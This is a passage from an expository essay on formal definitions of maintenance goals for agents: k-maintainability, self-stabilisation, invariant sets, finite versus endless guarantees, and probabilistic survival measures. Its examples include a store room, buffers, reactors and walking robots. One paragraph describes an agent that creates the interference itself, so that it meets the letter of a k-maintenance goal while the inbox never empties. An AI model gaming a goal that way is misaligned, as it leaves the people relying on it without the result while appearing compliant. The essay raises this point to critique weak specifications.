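Their alternative, k-maintainability, separates the agent's actions from exogenous actions, which are those of the environment. Suppose the system starts in one of a given set of states, and let E be the set of desired states. To find out whether a policy k-maintains E:

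1. List every state that the system can reach from its starting states when the agent follows the policy and the environment takes any exogenous actions open to it.
2. From each state on the list, let the agent follow the policy while the environment does nothing.
3. Check that the system is in E already or gets there within k steps.

If the environment interferes while the agent is returning to E, the system ends up in another state on the list, and the policy leads from there back to E. So the agent can always start again, but it may need k undisturbed steps in a row to reach E.

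Baral and colleagues illustrate this with two buffers that hold up to three objects each. New objects arrive in the first buffer. The agent can move an object from the first to the second, move one back, or process an object in the second, which removes it. Both buffers start empty, and the goal is to keep the first one empty.

We can write (2, 1) for two objects in the first buffer and one in the second. Suppose two objects arrive before the agent acts, giving (2, 0). The agent moves one across, giving (1, 1), but another arrives, and this continues until the state is (1, 3). The second buffer is now full, so the agent processes an object, giving (1, 2). Then an object arrives, the agent moves one across, and the state is (1, 3) again. This cycle can repeat forever without the first buffer ever emptying, and something similar can happen under any policy. In control theory, the goal is called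 not stabilizable, meaning no policy can guarantee □◇f without risking a state in which nothing more can happen.

But it is 6-maintainable. The worst state is (3, 3), from which the agent can process three objects and then move three across, reaching (0, 3) after six steps. From every other state it needs fewer. Emptying both buffers takes up to nine steps. The weaker goal of having at most two objects in the first buffer is stabilizable, because nothing can arrive while that buffer is full, so the agent gets to act.

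LTL can express k-maintainability if each state also records how the system got there. Let "interfered" be true in a state that an exogenous action has just produced. The requirement then becomes

□◇≤k (f ∨ interfered)

on every trace the policy can produce. A policy breaks it by going through k + 1 states in a row with neither an empty inbox nor any interference, so this is again something that a log can show. (The formula is slightly looser than the definition, because the state right after an interference counts as "interfered". In the buffer example, a policy can satisfy it with k = 5, since only a new arrival produces the worst state.)

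Baral and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a k-maintaining policy, or reports that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the system. If k stays below a fixed limit, the algorithm runs in linear time. By comparison, Pnueli and Rosner's 1989 method for building a program from any LTL formula can take time doubly exponential in the formula's length.

These fast times assume an explicit list of every state. If the description uses yes-or-no variables instead, twenty variables already give over a million states. The problem is then EXP-complete, so any algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. This holds even for k = 1 with predictable actions and only one exogenous action. Without exogenous actions, that case is only co-NP-complete, which most computer scientists believe is easier. So a short recovery time does not make planning easy if the environment can interfere.

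The earlier paper *Maintainability* (Nakamura, Baral and Bjäreland, 2000) defines a set of states as (k, l)-supportable if some policy always returns the system to a desired state within k steps, provided that at most l of those steps are exogenous. This is k-maintainability when l = 0, and it is as demanding as stabilizability when l = k, because every step may then be an interference. A manager can therefore choose l to set how much interference the agent must withstand.

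### Self-stabilising systems

In 1974, Dijkstra's work on computer networks led to a very similar idea. He considered a network where each machine can see only its own state and its neighbours' states. Some states of the whole network are "legitimate". The network is self-stabilising if it meets two conditions. It must reach a legitimate state after finitely many moves, whatever state it starts in and whatever order the machines move in, and every move from a legitimate state must lead to a legitimate state.

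Baral and colleagues regard self-stabilisation as essentially the same as k-maintainability for some k, with every state as a possible starting state. They see their contribution as constructing policies automatically, since people had designed self-stabilising protocols by hand and then proved them correct. Their algorithm doesn't directly replace that work, because their policies can use the state of the whole system and Dijkstra's machines can't.

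Dijkstra's requirement that a system stay in legitimate states rules out some policies that k-maintenance allows. In the buffer example, suppose the state is (0, 1) and no new objects arrive. An agent could move the object back into the first buffer, then across again, and repeat this forever. The first buffer would be empty only half the time, but the policy could still 6-maintain the goal, because the agent would always be close to a state where the buffer is empty. Dijkstra's condition excludes this policy because the agent's own move takes the system out of the desired states. A self-stabilising network satisfies ◇□p once outside faults stop, while a k-maintaining policy guarantees only □◇≤k p once interference stops, unless we also require that the agent not make p false.

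### Does the agent have to be the cause?

In the January example, the trace satisfies □p even though the agent is unplugged. In *Norm and Action* (1963), the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright treats preserving a state as a kind of act, which an agent can perform only if the state would otherwise cease. On this account, the agent can preserve the cold in July but not in January, when the cold would last without it.

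This test compares what happened with what would have happened without the agent, so it can give the wrong answer when there is a backup. If a second compressor would have started as soon as the first one stopped, the room would have stayed cold either way, even though the first compressor did the cooling.

k-maintainability involves a different comparison, between the states that might arise and what the policy would do in them. The agent with the stuck thermometer fails this test too if a warm spell is possible, because a warm room is then a reachable state and the agent would not cool it. The definition therefore rules out success by luck in the weather, but it doesn't rule out idleness. If nothing could ever warm the room, every reachable state would be a desired one, and a policy of doing nothing would 0-maintain the goal. By von Wright's standard, the idle agent would be preserving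 nothing.

The environment can also restore the condition without the agent's help. Suppose the room has no compressor, but the night air always cools it. Then □◇p is guaranteed, but the agent can't restore the condition itself, so the goal is stabilizable but not maintainable. Nakamura and colleagues claimed in 2000 that this combination was impossible. The 2008 paper accepts that it can happen when every path back to a desired state includes an exogenous action.

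The right test depends on what the manager wants to know. If she only cares whether January's stock spoiled, □p is enough. If she is deciding whether to leave the agent in charge in July, she needs to know what its policy does in a warm room, which she may not be able to learn from January's log. A requirement that the agent be the cause seems much less suitable as an objective for the agent itself, because the agent would have more spoilage to prevent if it left the door open than if it insulated the room.

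### Should interference excuse a failure?

The best reason to excuse failures that the environment causes is that a stricter goal may not help a planner choose a policy. If customers can flood the inbox, no policy guarantees □◇f, so a planner that looks for a guarantee will report no solution and won't rank a diligent policy above an idle one. k-maintainability distinguishes the two, because only the diligent policy can meet it.

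On the other hand, the customers' messages still go unanswered, whatever the agent's excuse. It would be absurd to say that an agent kept a reactor cool just because it would have done so if the pumps hadn't constantly failed. Whoever writes the model also decides what counts as interference. If a compressor breakdown is an exogenous action, an agent that neglects maintenance has an excuse for every breakdown that follows.

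An agent might even cause the interference itself. Suppose it answers every customer with a question, and each question brings another message, so the inbox is never empty. If the model treats incoming messages as exogenous, the policy can still k-maintain an empty inbox, because the agent would empty it if customers stopped writing. Baral and colleagues say they would rather have a robot take a path where no adversary keeps putting obstacles in front of it, but their definition does not include this preference.

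A graded excuse is harder to abuse. In robust LTL, if the environment breaks its assumption only finitely often, the agent may fail only finitely often. Tabuada and Neider also describe an approach by Roderick Bloem and colleagues that compares how often the system breaks its guarantee with how often the environment breaks its assumptions. A limit on that ratio would allow the agent a few warm minutes for each time a driver opened the door, but not a whole summer of warm temperatures. Someone would have to decide how to count violations.

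Limiting outside interference also helps. Nakamura and colleagues point out that database systems block external updates until the automatic repairs have finished. For a k-maintainable system whose steps each take at most t seconds, they suggest allowing only one outside action every k × t seconds. For the two buffers, at ten seconds a step, that would be one new object a minute.

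## Does being able to keep it for any finite time mean being able to keep it forever?

The manager can't test an agent forever, so she might settle for a weaker guarantee that, for any finite period she names, such as a year or a century, the agent has a plan to keep the room cold for that long. This doesn't imply that the agent can keep the room cold forever.

Say that a policy keeps p for T steps if p is true now and at each of the next T readings, whatever the surroundings do. There are then two claims to compare:

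- **The finite claim:** for every T, some policy keeps p for T steps.
- **The endless claim:** some policy keeps p for T steps, for every T.

An agent that can keep p true for any finite time T may use a different policy for each T, but to keep p true forever it needs a single policy that works for every T. Such a policy guarantees □p because an infinite trace satisfies □p exactly when all its finite beginnings do.

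If an agent can keep the condition true forever, it can keep it true for any finite time T, because the same policy works for every T. The converse doesn't follow from logic alone. There may be a policy for each T but no single policy that works for every T, just as every number has a larger one but no number is larger than all of them. Whether this happens depends on the states the agent can reach and the choices it has.

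### Working backwards from failure

Suppose the store room runs on mains power. Each minute, the agent can stay on the mains or switch to a small generator, from which it can't switch back. There are five states:

- A: the room is cold and on the mains. The next state is A or B, as the agent chooses.
- B: the room is cold and the generator has just started. The next state is C.
- C: the room is cold and fuel is low. The next state is D.
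- D: the room is cold and the tank is empty. The next state is X.
- X: the room is warm.

*Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control* (Bertsekas, 1972) studies how to keep an uncertain system inside a given region for all time. Its method works backwards from X₀, the set of all states where p is true. Each set Xₖ₊₁ consists of the states in X₀ from which the agent has an action that leads into Xₖ, whatever the surroundings do. So Xₖ is the set of states from which the agent can keep p true for k steps.

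| Set | States | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| X₀ | A, B, C, D | X is left out because the room is warm |
| X₁ | A, B, C | D drops out because it leads to X |
| X₂ | A, B | C drops out because it leads to D |
| X₃ | A | B drops out because it leads to C |
| X₄ | A | Nothing, because the agent can stay in A |

Once two successive sets are equal, all later ones are equal too. This final set is invariant, meaning that all its states satisfy the desired condition and the agent can always stay within it. It is the largest such set because no round removes a state that belongs to an invariant set, since the agent can always move from that state to one in the same set.

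Bertsekas proves that an agent can stay in a region forever from at least one starting state exactly when the region contains a nonempty invariant set. He also shows that the agent doesn't need a policy that changes with time, because one that depends only on the current state can do as well. Here that policy is "in A, stay on the mains".

### When long enough means forever

Suppose p is true in N states, where N is finite. Every round that changes the set removes at least one state, so at most N rounds can change it, and X_N is the final set. From any state in X_N, the agent has an action that leads to a state in X_N. If it always takes such an action, it keeps p true forever.

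So in a finite system with N states where p is true, an agent that can keep p true for N steps can keep it true forever. The argument is even shorter if nothing else can interfere. A run that keeps p true for N steps makes N + 1 visits to states where p is true, so it visits at least one of them twice. The agent can then repeat the actions between those two visits forever, as in the cyclic plans described earlier.

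Singh's *Applying the Mu-Calculus in Planning and Reasoning about Action* in effect defines maintenance by the finite claim. An agent maintains p if, for every depth, it has a tree of actions of that depth over which it knows p will stay true. The paper then shows that backward pruning gives the same answer as this definition in a model where each moment has finitely many successors. If the number of moments is finite, the pruning stops after at most that many rounds.

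The result can be a finite plan for an endless goal, even if the actions have unpredictable effects. In Singh's worked example, the agent does *a*, then *b* or *c* depending on where it ends up, then *a* again, which takes it back to the start. He also points out that a planner given one starting state needs to explore only the states the agent's actions might lead to, rather than every state in the model, and can discard an action as soon as one of its outcomes turns out to be hopeless.

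"Long enough" can be very long. If p is true in a million states, N steps of one minute each take almost two years. The theorem also requires a guarantee that p stays true for N steps, not just a log with N cold readings.

### Looking three steps ahead

The theorem guarantees that a suitable policy exists, but an agent may still choose the wrong one. Suppose an agent in A looks three steps ahead and accepts any plan that keeps the room cold throughout. Staying on the mains gives A, A, A, and switching to the generator gives B, C, D. Both plans keep the room cold for all three steps, so the agent will switch if the generator is slightly cheaper to run.

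A minute later, the agent is in B and looks three steps ahead again. It now sees C, then D, then X, and has no other option. Looking four steps ahead from A would have been enough to reveal X at the end of the generator plan. But if the tank had held one more minute of fuel, four steps would have been too few as well. Agent programs that check future states before acting can get trapped in the same way.

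A plan that works for T steps therefore may not be the beginning of a plan that works forever, even when a plan that works forever exists from the same state. The backward computation avoids this problem because it keeps going until the sets stop shrinking.

### A tank of any size

Now suppose there are no mains. The agent must first order one tank of fuel, which the supplier will deliver in any size but never refill. If the agent orders a tank of size n, there will be exactly n more cold readings, after which the room is warm.

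The finite claim is true here, because for any T the manager names, the agent can order a tank of size T. But any tank the agent orders eventually runs out of fuel, so the endless claim is false.

The backward computation does not reach the largest invariant set in this example. The starting state is in every set Xₖ, because there is always a big enough tank. The state just after the agent orders size n is removed at round n, and the later states in that corridor are gone by then too. After infinitely many rounds only the starting state is left, and every action from it leads to a removed state. One more round would remove the starting state too, so the largest invariant set is empty.

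Bertsekas describes the states that remain after every finite round as those from which the agent can stay in the region for any given number of steps, using a policy that may depend on that number. He warns that this set can be larger than the set of states from which the agent can stay in the region forever.

If the agent has only finitely many actions in each state, being able to keep p true for any finite time does mean being able to keep it true forever. Suppose that in some state, for every T, the agent has a policy that keeps p true for T steps. There are infinitely many values of T but only finitely many actions, so some action must be the first step of a working policy for infinitely many T. That action is then a good first step for every T, since a policy that keeps p true for a thousand steps also keeps it true for ten. Whatever happens after the agent takes this action, it can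 still keep p true for any finite time from the next state, so it can choose its next action the same way and continue forever.

This is essentially the proof of König's lemma, which states that an infinite tree has an infinite path if each point has only finitely many branches. The argument fails for the fuel tanks because each tank size works for only finitely many values of T.

Even with infinitely many actions, such as the settings on a compressor's dial between "off" and "full", being able to keep the goal true for any finite time can still mean being able to keep it true forever. Bertsekas proves that this follows if the sets of usable state-action pairs are compact. In ordinary physical models, they are compact if the states and actions come from closed, bounded ranges, the system responds to them continuously, and any disturbance is added on. A series of better and better dial settings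 then closes in on a setting that is at least as good as all of them. This doesn't work for the tanks, because their sizes grow without limit and there is no infinite tank.

A real supplier would have a largest tank. If that tank holds a million minutes' worth of fuel, the finite claim is also false, because no tank is big enough when the manager names a million and one minutes. But she would discover this only by naming a period of nearly two years.

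### Two meanings of "the agent can always keep it"

In logics for stating what an agent can bring about, the two claims become two meanings of the same formula. Temporal operators alone can't state what an agent can bring about, because they describe only a single trace. In *The Planning Spectrum*, Pistore and Vardi (2011) distinguish strong plans, which satisfy the goal on every possible trace, from weak plans, which satisfy it on at least one. For example, a weak plan for a cold room may work only if nobody ever opens the door.

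Between the two, they describe plans under which any partial run could still go on to satisfy the goal. This suits "pick up the block", because an agent that drops the block can try again. For "never let the room get warm", any such plan is already a strong one, because if every partial run can still satisfy □p, none of them contains a warm reading.

In alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), introduced by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the agents in group A have a strategy that makes φ true whatever the other agents do. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩□p therefore means that the group can keep p true forever. Checking this on a finite model takes polynomial time. *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Murano, Neider and Zimmermann, 2023) shows that checking still takes polynomial time when the five degrees of truth from robust LTL replace true and false. The value of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is then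 the highest degree of truth for φ that the group can enforce.

*Game-Theoretic Semantics for Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm, 2016) defines truth in ATL by a game between Eloise, who defends a formula, and Abelard, who attacks it. For the formula "the agent can keep the room cold forever", Eloise chooses the agent's actions and Abelard chooses everything else. Abelard wins if he can stop the game at a warm reading.

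In one version, called finitely bounded, Abelard must announce at the start how many steps he will need. Eloise hears the number before she chooses the agent's first action, so she can pick a different strategy for each number. The formula then expresses the finite claim. In the fuel example, Abelard might announce a thousand steps. Eloise can then order a tank of size one thousand, so he won't find a warm reading in time.

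She loses if Abelard may announce ω, the smallest infinite ordinal. He must replace it with a finite number after the first move, but by then she has ordered her tank, so he can name a number larger than its size. Goranko and colleagues prove that if the players may use large enough ordinals, the game always gives the same result as the standard semantics, even though each play ends after finitely many steps.

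Under the finitely bounded version, "the agent can always keep the room cold" is true before the agent orders its tank and false after any order it might place. The agent must therefore lose this ability by acting, so the law that □p is equivalent to "p, and ○□p" fails for what an agent can do. *CTL with Finitely Bounded Semantics* (Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm, 2017) shows the same failure in a simpler logic, where "on some path, p is always true" means that for every n there is a path on which p is true for n steps.

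The two semantics agree whenever each state has only finitely many immediate successors, and therefore on all finite models. A statement such as "the agent can always keep the room cold, but no action preserves this ability" can therefore be true only in an infinite model. *Alternating-time temporal logic ATL with finitely bounded semantics* (2019) confirms that full ATL with the finitely bounded semantics also has formulas that can be true only in infinite models.

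Goranko and colleagues compare the finitely bounded semantics to a for-loop, where the number of repetitions is set in advance, and the standard semantics to a while-loop, where it isn't. The finitely bounded semantics is reasonable if the manager will name a period before the agent has to order its tank. If she says "indefinitely", the agent has to order the tank without ever being given a period.

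### Finite proofs of an endless claim

The backward computation proves that an agent can keep p forever, provided that the computation stops. In a system with infinitely many states it may not. Liu and Ozay (2022), in *On the Convergence of the Backward Reachable Sets*, analyse a simple system that, with some invented numbers, could be a reactor. Let x be the difference in degrees between the reactor's temperature and its target. Each minute,

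x(next) = 1.1x + u + d

where u is the agent's correction, at most 2 degrees either way, and d is a disturbance of at most 1 degree either way. The goal is to keep x between −20 and 20.

From x = 10, the difference would grow to 11. The agent can bring it down to 9, and the worst disturbance puts it back at 10, so the agent can keep the difference between −10 and 10 forever. From x = 10.001, the worst disturbance leaves the difference at 10.0011 after one minute, and the excess over 10 can keep growing by 10% each minute. The agent can guarantee the goal for 96 minutes, but not for 97. This time can be made as long as we like by starting closer to 10, but still above it.

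So no single number of steps is long enough for every starting state. But if the agent can keep the condition true for every finite number of steps from a given starting state, it can also keep it true forever from that state, because the sets are compact.

Liu and Ozay compare two ways of computing the invariant set. The outside-in method, described above, starts with every permitted state and removes some each round. The inside-out method starts with a small set already known to be invariant and adds the states from which the agent can guarantee entering the current set. The table shows the largest permitted |x| after k rounds, starting from 20 and from 5.

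| Rounds | Outside-in | Inside-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 |
| 10 | 13.86 | 8.07 |
| 50 | 10.09 | 9.96 |

Both approach 10 but never reach it. But if an engineer stops after ten rounds, the outside-in set still includes states such as x = 13, from which the agent can't keep the reactor safe forever. The inside-out set is invariant after every round, so she can stop after any round and use the result. For linear systems, Liu and Ozay prove that the inside-out set approaches the largest invariant set exponentially fast if it eventually expands beyond the starting set in every direction.

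An engineer can test whether a candidate set is invariant, however it was found, by checking a single step. The set is invariant exactly when, from each of its states, the agent has a permitted action that keeps the next state in the set despite any disturbance. *The Maximal Positively Invariant Set* (2017) gives the corresponding test for a system in which the agent has no choices left to make. The backward computation has reached an invariant set when Xₖ is contained in Xₖ₊₁, though without further assumptions this may never happen.

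When the policy is already fixed, computer scientists call such a set an inductive invariant. Lamport's buffer proof and the thermostat proof at 4 °C both used one. Often the condition we want to keep true isn't inductive itself. Under the policy "if on the mains, stay there", the condition "the room is cold" isn't inductive, because D is a cold state that leads to a warm one. The stronger condition "the room is cold and on the mains" is inductive, and it implies what the manager wants. Much of the work in such a proof is finding a stronger condition that is inductive.

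A control barrier function serves the same purpose by measuring the remaining margin. For the store room, let h be 5 minus the temperature. Suppose the agent always acts so that h is at least 90% of what it was a minute earlier. At 2 °C, the margin is 3 degrees, so the room may warm by at most 0.3 degrees over the next minute, and at 4.9 °C it may warm by at most 0.01 degrees. After k minutes, the margin is at least 0.9ᵏ times its original value, which is always positive, so the room never reaches 5 °C. Engineers usually apply this idea in continuous time, where the condition limits how fast h may fall.

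The designer still has to show that the agent always has an action that meets the condition. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (2023) explains why reading h off the largest invariant set can fail. The boundary of that set may have corners, where h has no derivative, and the usual condition needs one. The paper proposes computing forwards instead.

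In receding-horizon control, an agent plans a fixed number of steps, carries out the first action, and then plans again. Invariant sets also fix the agent that looked three steps ahead, if it accepts only plans that end in a known invariant set. With {A} as that set, the agent rejects the generator plan A, B, C, D because it ends in D, outside the set, but it can still accept staying on the mains.

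Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility: if the agent has an acceptable plan now, it will have one at the next step. It can drop the action it has just taken, keep the rest of the old plan, and add one action that stays in the invariant set. If there are disturbances, the plan must include responses to them. The agent can therefore continue forever while planning only a few steps ahead at a time.

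The drawback is that the agent may reject states that it could have handled. Liu and Ozay note that a controller that plans N steps ahead in this way works from exactly the states that the inside-out method reaches in N rounds. If the reactor's controller plans ten steps and must end with x between −5 and 5, it finds no acceptable plan at x = 9, even though the agent could keep the reactor safe from there. It would find one if it planned seventeen steps.

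### If the model is wrong

Each of these proofs applies the same argument about a single step to every step, so a mistake about one step can invalidate the whole guarantee. An inductive invariant depends on the model including every possible transition, and a barrier function depends on the model being right about how fast the margin can shrink. A receding-horizon controller depends on both its predictions and the invariant set at the end of its plan.

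A robust invariant set protects only against disturbances up to the size the designer assumed. Suppose the disturbances in the reactor can reach 1.5 degrees instead of the assumed 1. The largest invariant set then runs from −5 to 5 instead of −10 to 10. An agent at x = 8 has a proof, based on the 1-degree limit, that it can continue forever, but if the disturbance stays at 1.5, x will exceed 20 within 17 minutes, whatever the agent does. If disturbances can be as strong as the agent's own corrections, there is no invariant set at all.

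Assuming larger disturbances makes the guarantee safer, but the agent then has it in fewer states. If the designer assumes the worst about everything, there may be no state in which the agent has a guarantee.

Adding one transition to the five-state example leaves the agent unable to guarantee a cold room forever from any state. Suppose the mains can fail, so that staying in A may lead to X. The first three rounds give the same sets as before, because the agent can rely on the generator for three steps. In the fourth round, A drops out, because staying on the mains might lead to X and switching leads to B, which has already dropped out. The longest guarantee the agent can get is three steps, and it must switch to the generator at once to get it.

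That would be terrible advice if the mains failed only once in ten years. The backward computation treats any possible failure as one that the surroundings can choose to bring about, so it gives the same result for a supply that fails every decade as for one that fails every hour. The model needs probabilities to distinguish the two.

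## What does the goal ask for when failure is certain in the long run?

Suppose the mains fail in any given minute with a small probability ε, and nothing else can power the compressor for long. This ε is a hazard, the probability that the condition fails at the next step, given that it has held so far. If it is the same at every step, the chance that the room stays cold for T steps is

(1 − ε)^T

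which tends to zero as T grows, however small ε is.

A policy with a hazard of 0.1 per step has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting 100 steps. With a hazard of 0.001, the chance is 90%. Any manager would choose the smaller hazard, but the infinitary reading ranks both policies equal to switching the compressor off at once, because the probability of □p is zero in all three cases.

So adding probabilities to the model isn't enough to stop the agent from switching to the generator at once, because both choices have zero probability of keeping the room cold forever. (A trace in which the mains never fail is still possible. All such traces together just have probability zero.)

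### Hazards that shrink fast enough

The hazard may also change over time, for instance because the agent keeps replacing weak parts. If εₜ is the hazard at step t, the chance of lasting T steps is the product

(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)…(1 − ε_T)

If every hazard is below 1, this product tends to a number above zero exactly when the hazards have a finite sum.

If εₜ = 1/(t + 1)², the hazards are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Most factors in the product cancel, leaving a probability of (T + 2)/(2(T + 1)) that the agent has not failed by step T. This tends to 1/2, so the agent has an even chance of never failing. If εₜ = 1/(t + 1), the hazards are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the product is 1/(T + 1), which tends to zero. The agent still fails with probability one, even though its hazard falls at every step and tends to zero.

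Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), the chance of lasting T steps is at most e^(−S), where S is the sum of the first T hazards. This bound tends to zero if the sum grows without limit as T increases. If the sum stays finite, the hazards after some step add up to less than 1/2. An agent that reaches that step has a better than even chance of lasting forever, and its chance of reaching it is above zero.

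Any fixed minimum yearly chance of failure, however small, reduces a compressor's chance of never failing to zero. If the chance of failure were instead 10% in the first year and halved every year after that, the compressor would have about an 81% chance of never failing. But the risk of floods and fires doesn't halve every year.

### Reaching a state where nothing can go wrong

In a Markov decision process, the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state. If there are finitely many states and actions, the agent's best chance of keeping p true forever (□p) equals its best chance of reaching, before p fails, a state from which it can keep p true forever with probability one.

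*Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) recounts that the agent can get the best probability with a rule that depends only on the current state. Under such a rule, we call a cold state exposed if some possible sequence of events leads from it to a warm one. If there are N cold states, the shortest such sequence takes at most N steps. Since there are finitely many exposed states, the chance of failing within N steps is at least some δ > 0 from every one of them. A run that stays among exposed states survives each block of N steps with probability at most 1 − δ, so the probability that it does so forever is zero. With probability one, then, a run either fails or reaches a cold state that isn't exposed.

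In a finite model, every possible sequence of events that leads to a warm room has positive probability, so the agent can keep the room cold with probability one from exactly the states in the largest invariant set. The specific probabilities affect only the agent's chance of reaching that set.

Suppose the agent can move the stock to a deep cellar that is always cold, with a 10% chance that the stock gets warm on the way. In the store room, the hazard is 0.001 a day. Moving the stock at once gives the highest probability of □p, 0.9. But a manager who needs the stock for only three months should leave it where it is, because the store room gives a better chance of keeping it cold for any period up to 105 days.

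*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) proves a similar result for systems with continuous states. It assumes a compact safe set, continuous dynamics, and independent disturbances that can come arbitrarily close to any point of a known compact set. Under these conditions, some starting state has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set. The paper's method first computes such a set using only the dynamics and the range of the disturbances, then uses sampled disturbances to bound the chance of safely reaching that set within a finite time.

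The result can fail when the states are unbounded. Suppose the compressor runs on a tank with no maximum size, which starts with ten days' fuel. Depending on deliveries, the level each day rises by one day's fuel with probability 0.6 or falls by the same amount with probability 0.4. A long enough run of bad days can empty the tank from any level, so there is no invariant set. But the chance that it ever runs dry is (0.4/0.6)¹⁰, or about 1.7%, because the level tends to rise and the risk of running dry falls quickly as it does. A tank with any maximum size eventually runs dry with probability one.

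### Ranking policies that all fail in the end

If the manager can't reach a safe haven, she needs another way to compare policies. Suppose she can choose between two compressors. The old one has a constant hazard of 0.01 a day. The new one has a 50% chance of failing on its first day, after which its hazard is 0.006 a day. Repairs take ten days for the old compressor and two for the new one. A repaired compressor has the same hazard as a newly installed one of its type.

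| Measure | Old compressor | New compressor |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of □p | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of lasting 30 days | 74% | 42% |
| Chance of lasting a year | 2.6% | 5.6% |
| Expected time to first failure | 100 days | 84 days |
| Factor by which survival shrinks each day, in the long run | 0.990 | 0.994 |
| Long-run share of cold days, with repairs | 91% | 98% |

The new compressor often fails at once but otherwise tends to last longer than the old one. The old compressor has the longer expected time to first failure, while the new one has the slower decay. Both measures are valid, but they give different weight to the new compressor's immediate failures and its later durability.

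Survival to a date is the easiest of them to explain to a customer. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2011), in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, describe a logic that can state it, with an "always" that covers only the next k steps and a limit on its probability. An agent can find the best policy by working backwards, much as it computed the sets Xₖ. Let wₖ(s) be the best chance of k more cold steps from state s. Then w₀(s) is 1 if s is cold, every wₖ(s) is 0 if s is warm, and for a cold state

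wₖ₊₁(s) = the highest average of wₖ(next state) that any action gives

The resulting policy can depend heavily on the date. Suppose the mains in the five-state example fail with probability 0.001 a minute, and the generator is sure to run for three minutes. The best way to survive an hour is to stay on the mains for 57 minutes and then switch to the generator, which leaves the tank empty at the end of the hour. Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes*, note that generally no single policy is best for every finite horizon.

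The manager can soften the goal by repeatedly asking for a finite guarantee. An example formula from Forejt and colleagues requires a system that isn't working to reach, with probability one, a state from which it has a better than 99% chance of working for the next 100 time units. If this applies after every failure, the requirement has no end date, and a system that is sure to fail again can still meet it.

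Policies can also be ranked by expected time to first failure, which doesn't require choosing a date. This is the sum of the chances of surviving 0 steps, 1 step, 2 steps and so on, which comes to 1/ε for a constant hazard ε. The policies with hazards 0.1 and 0.001 score 10 and 1,000 steps. But the expected time doesn't reflect how likely a long run is. A policy that fails tomorrow with probability 99%, and otherwise lasts a million days, has an expected time of about 10,000 days, so it ranks above a policy that is sure to last 5,000. The expected time can even be infinite when failure has probability one. If the hazard at step t is 1/(t + 1), half of all runs fail at the first step, but the expected time is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite.

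The decay rate suits someone who knows that the run will be long but not how long. In a finite model under a fixed rule, the chance of surviving T steps usually behaves like Cλ^T for large T, and the policy with the larger λ ranks higher. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues study a similar comparison for the goal of avoiding a bad state, in which one policy overtakes another if, at every horizon beyond some point, it is less likely to have reached that state. The new compressor overtakes the old one at day 171. They show that if the transition probabilities have no special coincidences, some rule based only on the current state overtakes every other such rule.

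Overtaking doesn't rank every pair of policies, though. In one of their examples, adapted here to a cold room, one policy has a hazard of 1/2 at every step and the other cycles through hazards of 0, 7/8 and 0. The second policy is ahead after one step, behind after two and level after three. This pattern repeats forever, so neither policy overtakes the other.

The decay rate also does not depend on C, which reflects everything that happens early on. If the new compressor failed on its first day 999,999 times in a million, λ would still be 0.994 and it would still eventually overtake the old one, but by then almost no compressors of either kind would be working.

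None of these measures gives the agent a reason to do anything after the first failure. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) writes survival for n steps as the expected value of a product, with a factor of 1 for each step inside the safe set and 0 for each step outside, so the product stays at 0 after the first step outside. The long-run share of time inside the safe set, or availability, does reward repair, so it suits a store room whose stock can survive a warm day. But it gives little weight to any single failure. A reactor that overheats once a year and is back in service two days later has an availability of over 99%.

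### Robots that walk until they fall

Walking robots are a good test of these measures because, on rough ground, they may walk well for a very long time and still be certain to fall eventually. Byl and Tedrake (2009), in *Metastable Walking Machines*, call such behaviour "metastable", a term from physics. They argue that calling these machines unstable is misleading, even though the probability of eventually falling is one on many kinds of random terrain, such as terrain with Gaussian variation. They propose comparing machines by the expected number of steps before a fall. All their figures come from calculations on simplified models, not from a physical robot.

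Byl and Tedrake's simplest model is the rimless wheel, a set of spokes that rolls downhill from one spoke to the next. With eight spokes on a constant 8° slope, it rolls forever. When they vary the slope at random at each step, with a standard deviation of 1.5°, the wheel eventually stops with probability one, after about 643,600 steps on average.

The calculation divides the wheel's possible speeds into 250 values, adds a "failed" state that the wheel can never leave, and puts the probabilities of moving between states in a matrix. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is 1. The second largest, λ₂, is 0.999998446, and it is the factor by which the probability of survival shrinks at each step in the long run. The third is about 0.5, so the influence of the starting speed roughly halves with each step, and after a few steps the hazard is almost constant at 1 − λ₂. The expected time to failure is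 about 1/(1 − λ₂) steps.

Expected time to failure and decay rate give the same ranking for machines like the wheel. The two compressors differ because the new one's survival depends heavily on its first day, while the wheel's starting state soon stops affecting its chance of failure.

Byl and Tedrake also find that the wheel more often goes from an ordinary speed to failure in a single step than slows gradually to a stop. A manager who checked only that it was rolling well at the moment would rarely see a failure coming.

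Their two passive two-legged walkers have no motors and differ in how their mass is distributed. Both can walk down a constant 4° slope forever. If the slope varies with a standard deviation of 0.5°, both eventually fall, one after an expected 180,000 steps and the other after about 20. The infinitary reading depends only on whether they walk forever, so it doesn't distinguish between them on either surface.

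Byl and Tedrake also computed policies for a walker with a hip motor and a toe push, choosing actions to make the expected walk as long as possible. The policies are approximate, partly because the calculation discounts later steps. On ground whose height changed at each step with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the walker lasted about 76 steps when its policy used only these statistics and about 12,000 when it also used the height of the next step.

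On known terrain that repeated every seven metres, the walker often settled into a pattern of about twenty footholds that it could repeat forever. This is a looping plan like those for the store room.

### A guarantee for the next hour

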